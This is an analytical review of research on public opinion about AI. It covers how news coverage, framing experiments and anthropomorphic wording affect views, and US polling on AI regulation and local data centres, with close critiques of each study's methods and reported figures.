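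But self-interest doesn't explain everything the experts said. They were at least as worried as the public about inaccurate information and biased decisions, both of which reflect badly on their own products. Only about one in ten in either group expected AI to be good for elections. The experts were much less worried about jobs and human connection, subjects on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Their views therefore support the public's fears about errors and bias more strongly than they count against its fears about jobs.

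The question about the country's future is also partly about values, so neither group's answers to it can be simply right or wrong.

### Is worry a form of ignorance?

Many researchers assume that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that teaching them about it would reassure them. Social scientists call this assumption the deficit model. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, says in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that a University College London survey found this belief among AI researchers.

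Modhvadia disagrees with them. Modhvadia and a co-author at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported on a survey that asked 3,513 UK adults about specific uses of AI instead of AI in general. People's opinions varied with the use, and Modhvadia argues that they had a good sense of what AI could mean for society without knowing the technical details. For example, Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned about facial recognition in policing, which disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and people can know that the police stop people like them more often without knowing how the technology works.

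The same survey shows that people can also miss a danger because they don't know how AI is used. While 61% of respondents had heard of large language models, only 18% knew that AI might be used to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Telling the other 82% about this use could well make them more worried.

American data also count against a simple deficit model. Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more pessimistic about AI's effect on creative thinking. In that group, 61% expected AI to make people worse at it, compared with about four in ten of the older group. This evidence is limited because people who have heard a lot about AI may not understand it.

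Some worry rests on false beliefs. Communications of the ACM also describes British focus groups whose assumptions about military AI came largely from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media. It cites German research that linked a tendency to believe conspiracy theories with more negative views of AI. Both sides of the dispute can therefore point to real cases. To find out which kind of case is more typical, researchers would have to ask the same people which risks they fear and what they know about those risks.

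### Does following the news change people's views?

Comparing the topics in the news with the public's fears can't show whether one influenced the other. Several researchers have instead asked individuals how much news they follow and what they think of AI. But people choose their news, so the two can be strongly correlated even if news has no effect.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 300 like AI and 700 don't. Technology news interests 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its audience is 210 people who like AI and 140 who don't. Of that audience, 60% like AI, compared with 14% of everyone else (90 of 650). A single survey would find this 46-point gap, although no article had changed anyone's mind. The gap comes from self-selection, and when people follow the news because of their opinion of AI, it is also a case of reverse causation, because the supposed effect, their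 opinion, came first.

Eom and colleagues write that paying attention to media, especially stories about the political or ethical side of new technologies, "increased" support for AI research and funding, but one survey can't establish that. The percentages in their summary also seem to be attached to the wrong questions.

| Support for | All respondents | Attentive to media, as published | Attentive to media, if two labels were swapped |
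|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 61.2% | 55.8% | 69.9% |
| Federal funding of AI research | 46.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |
| Industry funding of AI research | 52.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |

The published figures show attentive people as less supportive of research than everyone else, which contradicts the sentence the figures are meant to support. If the first two labels are swapped, the figures show attentive people as 8 to 9 points more supportive on all three questions. The summary has the same problem with education. It gives 54.5% as college graduates' support for research, but that number appears in the detailed table for federal funding. The swap is likely but unconfirmed, because the detailed table for research repeats the federal funding figures and there is no table for media attention. The report also doesn't relate media attention to perceived risk, so none of these numbers concern fear.

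### Interviewing the same people twice

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reduced the problem of self-selection by interviewing people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. They then asked whether following technology news in March predicted support in the autumn among people who had started with the same opinion. In simplified form, their result was:

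autumn support = 0.48 × spring support + 0.10 × news use + other factors

News use had four levels, from less than a few times a month (0) to nearly every day (3). A person who followed technology news nearly every day would be 0.3 points more supportive on a five-point scale than an otherwise similar person who rarely did, which is a modest difference.

Brewer and colleagues think the tone of the news explains it. Of 114 stories from major American newspapers and broadcasters between the two surveys, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a source of danger. But when the researchers asked people in March what came to mind about AI, more mentioned a danger (13%) than a benefit (9%). The most common specific danger was AI taking over or ending the world, followed by surveillance and job loss. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, often *The Terminator*. People who followed technology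 news were more likely to mention both benefits and dangers, which suggests that the news gave them more to say about both.

The link between following the news and growing support for AI was stronger among people who watched science fiction or often talked about technology. Among people who rarely did either, following the news predicted no change in support. Magazines, documentaries, podcasts and social media didn't predict support for AI, which doesn't fit well with the idea that favorable coverage generally wins people over.

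Repeated interviews are better evidence than a single survey, but they don't rule out every other explanation. A new software job in early 2020, for example, might have led someone first to read technology news and then to like AI more. Short questionnaires also measure opinions imperfectly, so two people with the same score in March might not have held the same view. The study took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when few people had knowingly used a system like it. It also measured support for AI, not fear of AI or the accuracy of people's beliefs about it.

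### Which news people use

The amount of news people follow may matter less than where they get it. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans which media they used and what they thought of scientists in three fields. Respondents judged, for example, whether the scientists were trustworthy, unbiased and careful about unintended consequences. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these ratings political ideology and media use predicted.

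| Ratings of | Year | Predicted from ideology alone | Predicted from ideology and media use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2023 | 31% | 49% |
| Scientists in general | 2024 | 20% | 35% |
| Scientists in general | 2025 | 17% | 38% |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 7% | 17% |
| AI scientists | 2025 | 2% | 7% |

The last column includes ideology, so media use contributes roughly the difference between the two columns. That difference is about 18 points for climate scientists, compared with about 10 points for AI scientists in 2024 and 5 points in 2025. Whether someone watches Fox News is therefore a good predictor of their opinion of climate scientists but a poor one of their opinion of AI scientists.

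People rated AI scientists lowest of the three groups, and rated them worst on unintended consequences, at an average of 2.3 out of 5 in 2025. Walter and colleagues note that this fits the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but they leave open whether the media caused it. They measured media use in March 2023, before they measured opinions of AI scientists in 2024 and 2025. But unlike Brewer and colleagues, they had no earlier measure of the same opinions, so they can't rule out that people who already distrusted AI scientists preferred certain outlets.

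News could still influence views of AI despite the weak link. If every outlet warned about AI to a similar degree, all their audiences could become more worried, and the outlet someone used still wouldn't predict how worried they were. The six-country study found that American outlets on the left and right emphasized different harms, but both reported many.

National trends can reflect such a shared effect, but they don't show what caused it. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when coverage surged and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. Over the next two years, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%, while concern fell to 50%.

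## Experiments that show people news about AI

Survey experiments randomly assign people to read different texts, which avoids the self-selection that can distort even repeated interviews. If the groups are large and researchers treat them alike, differences in their answers should come from the texts. Researchers have used single sentences, headlines, full articles and packets of several articles. The results vary with the length of the text and how closely the questions match it.

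### How far one article can move opinions

*Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports an experiment with mock news articles. The survey, conducted in May 2024, included 3,165 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through face recognition and personalized lessons. Another group read a 405-word article about the harm AI could do in the same areas, for instance that students might no longer learn to write. The control group read only the definition. All three groups then answered the same questions on seven-point scales.

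| Question | Benefit article, compared with control | Risk article, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
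| Does science solve problems more than it creates them? | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

A drop of 0.80 would result if four in five readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. That is a large effect for a text that takes about two minutes to read. The paper's text gives exactly the same figures for the second and third rows, which cover different questions. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, so at least one of the rows is doubtful.

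A single sentence about AI had much less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and the rest read both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.50 with no sentence, 2.59 after the hopeful one and 2.41 after the alarming one. Support differed clearly between the hopeful and alarming sentences, but neither result differed clearly from the result with no sentence. Palm and colleagues describe the same results as 58% support with no sentence, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the alarming one.

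Pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with images of the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

The largest shift in answers came on a question that closely matched the text. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a favorable paragraph about AI and energy, an unfavorable one, or none. The favorable paragraph said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies and low-carbon power. The unfavorable one said putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

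On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The favorable paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points and the unfavorable one lowered it by 29.4, so the gap between their readers was a quarter of the scale. The equivalent gap was a fifth of the scale for Palm and colleagues' question about AI's effects and less than a twentieth for Bingaman and colleagues' measure of support.

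Opinions on broader subjects changed less. The unfavorable paragraph lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third as much as it changed views on the environment, and the favorable one had no clear effect. But the paragraphs differed in more than tone, since the favorable one was about buildings, while the unfavorable one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT.

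### A problem with removing fast readers

Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, which is too little time to read 400 words properly. The control group had no article, so this rule didn't remove its hasty members. The researchers analyzed 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the three groups started out the same size, more than a third of the people who received an article were missing from the analysis.

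This matters if hasty people have different opinions. Suppose they make up 36% of the public and rate regulation 0.6 points less important than everyone else. Removing them from one group would raise its average by about 0.2 points (0.36 × 0.6), even though nobody had changed their mind. That is about as large as the risk article's effect on support for regulation. The same bias could have hidden a real fall in support among people who read the benefit article.

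Removing fast readers can't explain why the two articles pushed opinions about AI's effects in opposite directions, because the researchers removed them from both groups. The 1.20-point gap between those groups is therefore the most trustworthy result in the study. The finding that bad news had twice the effect of good news is weaker, because the removal could have produced that difference. If it lowered both groups' averages by 0.2 points, two equal effects of 0.6 points would appear as +0.4 and −0.8.

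Brodeur and colleagues handled this better by removing the same share of people, the fastest 5%, from every group, including the control group. They too found that the unfavorable text had the larger effect on beliefs, though their two texts differed in subject as well as tone.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies argue that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked images. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

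Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about extinction, one only about present harms and one only about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

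The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with no headlines. "Clear" marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
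|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (clear) | – | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (clear) | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are above zero, though ratings of those harms should have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people from them. The exception, −0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

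The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss other dangers. They are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate every danger highly but have limited time to read about them. Rankings would be a stricter test because people would have to put one danger above another. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two studies, but their published conclusion is based on the ratings.

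Distraction could also happen in institutions. A legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget, so one subject can displace another even if voters care about both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

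### Content, wording and messenger

A text can influence readers through its facts and arguments, its wording or the person it quotes. Critics of AI journalism often object to the wording, especially words that describe AI as having a mind. In one large sample, however, fewer than one in ten articles about language models used such words. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they affect how people see AI.

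The researchers prepared two versions of three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest videos or products. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible for AI's harms, whether people will lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected answers from 815 Americans who passed a reading test, including 97 who read a separate packet about severe risks.

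Hou and colleagues analyzed the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one explanation than another, so it can support the conclusion that a text had no meaningful effect, while an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. When the researchers combined the articles on both technologies, they found evidence against a difference between the two kinds of wording on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result on the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, about whether AI will match human teachers.

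The 97 people who read about severe risks were given a packet that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if their average answer had shifted than if it had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed.

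The finding on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, confidence would have fallen regardless of what people read. The analysis of the severe-risk packet had no comparison group to rule this out. The question about society was simpler, and its answers shifted much more strongly.

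In a short writing task afterward, these readers also described a chatbot in more human-like terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, slightly lower than another of 2.9 that they call weak.

In the experiment, the subject of a text changed opinions in one sitting, while the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" made little or no difference. Mind language could still be harmful, because its effects might build up over years of headlines or be too small to detect with 815 people.

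A German study seems to show the opposite. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which 862 people were given a news article about research where a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risks. It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, described it as precise and objective, or gave no such description. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows trust on a seven-point scale compared with the risk article that had no added description.

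| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The progress article raised trust by 0.43 points when there was no added description, and hardly at all in the other two cases. Its average effect across the three cases was about 0.14 points. Readers who had already learned that the chatbot was precise seem to have gained little reassurance from an upbeat article.

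The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of wording. Replacing "how they think" with "the mechanisms behind them" barely changes the facts of an article. Calling a chatbot precise and objective is a claim about its reliability, which readers had reason to take into account. Journalists who worry about misleading readers should probably worry more about adjectives like "precise" and "objective" than about verbs like "think".

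The German results are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. The researchers' original registered rules would have excluded nearly three-quarters of participants for giving identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. The researchers relaxed the rule before analyzing the data. Some people may have meant those answers, but others were probably answering carelessly.

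Brodeur and colleagues attributed their paragraphs either to scientists or to a news article. The source clearly affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for smart fridges. The test was narrow, because both sources are fairly respectable and the news version also reported research. A company, a politician or an activist might get a different reaction. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that varies both the message and its source, using news themes such as racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Their abstract doesn't give results.

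### Reading about AI and dealing with it

If people learned about AI mainly from experience, news would matter less as more of them used it. Margalit and Raviv compared experience with news in an experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and 1,502 completed all three stages. In February 2023, the workers first said how much they supported letting algorithms replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who gets food stamps.

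A few days later, the workers learned which of two jobs they would get. One paid $3 and supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. Some read that an algorithm had made the choice, others that a member of staff had. In fact chance decided, and everyone did the same work, which was to rate the tone of eight expert comments. For some workers the comments were mostly hopeful about AI, for others mostly critical, and for the rest they were about fashion. Four to seven days after that, a seemingly unrelated employer asked for their opinions again. (An announcement by King's College London puts this last survey "weeks later".)

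Working for an algorithm did not change people's opinions about AI in government, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. Of the workers who had an algorithm as their boss, 73% remembered it. Workers with an algorithm as their boss were also less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. One rejected worker complained, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally". But the workers don't seem to have connected this experience with who should decide on food stamps.

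Workers who read hopeful comments about AI became 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read critical comments became 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders, where opposition was strongest, hardly changed. Comments about fashion had no such effect, whatever their tone, so the hopeful comments about AI did more than put people in a good mood. Workers who started out skeptical of AI also became more favorable after reading hopeful comments, which is evidence that people don't just accept whatever fits their existing views.

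Hopeful comments had a stronger effect than critical ones here, the reverse of what Palm and colleagues found. The workers had mostly opposed AI in government from the beginning, so they may have learned little from the critical comments. The conflicting results are a good reason not to assume that bad news about AI is always more persuasive than good news.

The experiment tested one brief encounter with one algorithm, before most of its participants had heard of ChatGPT, so it does not show that years of using chatbots have no effect or that experience is useless for judging reliability. A worker who gets a bad assignment from an unseen algorithm learns almost nothing about how often algorithms make mistakes, but someone who checks a chatbot's answers might.

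In a second experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, another 868 Germans read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labor shortages, then asked a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article had no clear direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. The worrying version increased fear, which lowered trust by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The effect may have been weaker than in the first experiment because using the chatbot gave people better evidence than the article did. But the article also covered a different subject from the one in the first experiment, which could explain the difference too.

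### Opinions about regulation move less

In both experiments that reported effects on views about regulation, those views changed less than beliefs about AI's impact. In Palm and colleagues' study, the risk article lowered ratings of AI's effects by 0.80 points but raised the rated importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the unfavorable paragraph lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29.4 points and raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points, less than a fifth as much.

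Even those smaller effects are uncertain. Removing fast readers could account for much of the first effect. For the second, Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. If there were no real effect, a result at least that strong would have a 2.7% probability of arising by chance on their test, but 5.4% on the more common two-sided test, just above the usual 5% threshold.

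Good news about AI did not clearly reduce support for regulation in either study. After the favorable paragraph, support for environmental rules fell by 4.2 points, which could have been due to chance. People can expect AI to improve medicine and still want someone to check it first, as they do with drugs. Support was also already fairly high in Brodeur and colleagues' control group, at 42 on the scale from −100 to 100.

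The favorable paragraph had a much larger effect on a policy that matched its subject, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. A story about one use of AI may therefore change opinions about rules or funding for that use more than opinions about regulating AI in general. The experiments also asked about regulation without mentioning its drawbacks, so they can't show whether a worrying article would make anyone accept higher prices or slower progress.

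### How a survey differs from following the news

Participants in these experiments had to read texts that many of them would otherwise have skipped. If one person in ten would choose to read an article like the one on AI's risks, and it affected those readers as much as it affected Palm and colleagues' participants, the average effect across the public would be 0.08 points instead of 0.80. The article might affect those readers less, because people who seek out such articles probably know more about AI already. But they might also spread its effect by discussing it with people who never read it.

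Most of the texts were also more one-sided than ordinary news. Only a third of the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned benefits alone or costs alone. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both the hopeful and the alarming sentence, average support was 2.55, which was between the averages for each sentence alone and close to the average for no sentence. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) also included competing views, in an experiment with tweets about AI image generators. Few other experiments do, so researchers know more about the effects of one-sided texts than about the effects of the mixed coverage people usually see.

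Most participants answered questions within minutes of reading. Some of the effect may have worn off within hours, and only Margalit and Raviv waited several days to check. They also disguised the link between the text and the final survey, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that many participants did not simply repeat what they had read, even though they answered immediately. When asked what effect on the environment the text described, participants gave average answers above 70 for the favorable paragraphs and below −70 for the unfavorable ones. Their own opinions averaged about 29 and −21, so they had understood the message but accepted only part of it.

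Real news is also repeated. Thirty similar headlines might change beliefs much more than one, or the first might have nearly all the effect. These experiments can't show which is true, because each gave people texts in a single session. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, 2018) points out that randomly controlling what the public sees in the news is usually impossible. Researchers sometimes look for natural experiments instead, such as Fox News reaching some towns before others. National coverage of AI rarely allows such a clear comparison, since everyone can read the same story online on the same morning.

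### Opinions changed, but nobody checked them

None of these experiments tested whether reading news made people's beliefs about AI more accurate. They measured hope, worry, trust and support for policies, or beliefs about the future that had no known correct answer. The German article about patients' questions reported a specific research result, but the researchers didn't check participants' beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy against that result.

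Brodeur and colleagues' experiment shows that persuading readers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Both of their paragraphs drew on published research, and both could be right, since AI can save energy in buildings while using a lot of it in data centers. Yet the favorable paragraph moved the average from 8.5 to 29, and the unfavorable one moved it to −21. If there were a correct answer on that scale, the favorable paragraph would have brought the average closer to it only if the answer was above about 19, and the unfavorable one only if it was below about −6. The answer can't be both, so at least one paragraph made its readers less accurate on average, and both did if the answer was between those two values.

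Every version of the text also made people rate themselves as less informed about AI and the environment, by 3.7 to 5.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If they had overestimated their knowledge, the lower ratings could be slightly more accurate. But the study didn't test what they knew, so they could equally have lost confidence that was justified.

A few of the questions asked for forecasts that researchers could eventually check. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various harms were within ten years, or by 2034, and Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would be as good as human doctors within 10 to 20 years. But a rating of 7 out of 10 can't be used to calculate a Brier score, because it isn't a probability of 70%.

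Steyvers and colleagues reworded a chatbot's explanations and found that people became better at judging its answers. This came closer to the missing test, but participants read the chatbot's explanations rather than a journalist's account of what it could do.

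## Public demand for AI regulation

In the experiments, news changed opinions about regulation less than it changed beliefs about what AI would do. One reason may be that support for regulation is already high among people with very different views of AI.

### How many people want AI regulated

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, which asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" was 65% in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 8% answered "too much" in each survey.

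Other pollsters got similar totals with different questions. In September, most adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people wanted more or less regulation and published the answers in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

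| Answer | When in 2026 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly | September | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |
| AI needs more regulation | October | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

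A majority of every group in the table wants more control, though support is higher among Democrats than Republicans. Part of that gap may depend on which party is in office. The parties differed by 22 points in the summer when Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, which in 2026 was largely that of a Republican administration. They differed by 13 points when Navigator asked how much regulation people want.

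Majorities supported AI regulation in two surveys that mentioned a possible drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though the question gave no size for the slowdown. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored five proposals then before Congress.

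The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) summarizes the largest survey, which had nearly 21,000 respondents across all 50 states. According to Northeastern University, opinions about regulation didn't follow the usual divide between Republican and Democratic states. People in Missouri and Washington felt most strongly that there was too little oversight, while those in New York and Tennessee worried most about government overreach. But the survey averaged only about 420 people per state, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 points. In a ranking of 50 states, some will land at the top or bottom by chance. Four states at the extremes are therefore weak evidence that party doesn't matter, especially since individual Democrats and Republicans clearly differ in the national polls.

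Politicians have the most reason to listen to people who vote. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) checked respondents against commercial voter files and found that voters favored regulation more than non-voters did.

### Supporting regulation without voting on it

Far fewer Americans treat AI as a priority than want more regulation of it. When Navigator asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Since 66% wanted more regulation, at least 45% wanted more regulation but left AI out of their top five.

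Voters gave similar answers about the November midterm elections. In Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), in which 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, because a voter can prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, and still choose based on the economy.

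The share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Over the same ten months, the share wanting more regulation rose by only 6 points. Agenda-setting would produce this pattern, and the steepest rise in AI's importance to the public came in the weeks when the danger of AI was leading the evening news. But people were also hearing from candidates and seeing protests against new data centers, and the polls can't separate these influences from the news.

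Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to choose. Voters in Quinnipiac's poll thought Democrats would handle it better, by 42% to 29%. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month. In the AP-NORC survey, the parties were almost level, at 23% and 21%, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. The answer options probably explain some of this disagreement. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered that answer, and 13% did.

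### Data centers

Opinion has moved much further on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. In the first Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, and four months later 61% did. Opposition rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took both surveys, so the increase doesn't come from a change in who answered.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that support for building data centers across the United States fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to 45% that December and about 36% in April 2026. People are only slightly more tolerant of distant data centers. In New Jersey, 72% opposed a data center in their own town and 62% opposed one anywhere in the state, according to the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh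 the Benefits* (2026).

Most opposition to data centers seems to be about the buildings rather than AI. Change Research asked some voters about data centers that power technologies such as AI, and others about data centers that store and process information. Opposition was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it. In the Annenberg survey, people who used AI heavily were almost as opposed as people who never used it (60% and 64%), and expectations of AI's effect on the country didn't change while opposition to data centers rose. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that most Americans wanted construction slowed or halted, amid concerns about energy and water.

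The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* seems to contradict this. In June 2026 the institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out, but only 38% did if it came with safety guardrails. The 19-point drop doesn't show what people originally objected to. It may have been AI, but a building that comes with promises also sounds like a better deal than one that comes with none.

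### Two routes to the same demand

Two people with nearly opposite beliefs about what AI can do might both tell a pollster that the government has done too little to regulate it. One thinks chatbots often get facts wrong and might want companies to test them before release and pay for the harm they do. The other thinks AI will soon outperform most workers and might want limits on its development, or protection for jobs.

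If 70% of people who underrate AI and 70% of people who overrate it wanted more regulation, total support would be 70% regardless of the size of each group. We couldn't use that total to tell whether the public tends to underrate or overrate AI.

Real groups come surprisingly close to this. The table compares what groups in the summer Annenberg survey expected from AI with their views on its regulation.

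| Group | AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Never used AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Used it lightly | 40% | 70% |
| Used it heavily | 29% | 63% |
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Independents | 46% | 61% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |

Nonusers were 25 percentage points more likely than heavy users to expect a negative effect, but only 8 points more likely to say the government had done too little. With samples of this size, the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Navigator similarly found that 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love AI wanted more regulation.

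Democrats and Republicans differed more over regulation than over AI's overall effect. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect, but 22 points more likely to say the government had done too little. The parties were further apart on particular effects. For example, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 58% and 37% expected it to be bad for the environment. Those differences could explain some of the gap over regulation, but general attitudes toward government rules probably explain a good deal of it too.

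How much people use AI is only a rough guide to what they think it can do. A heavy user may have seen many of its mistakes, and a nonuser may avoid it because it seems too powerful. The Annenberg center's published breakdowns cover party, age and use, but not what people think AI can do.

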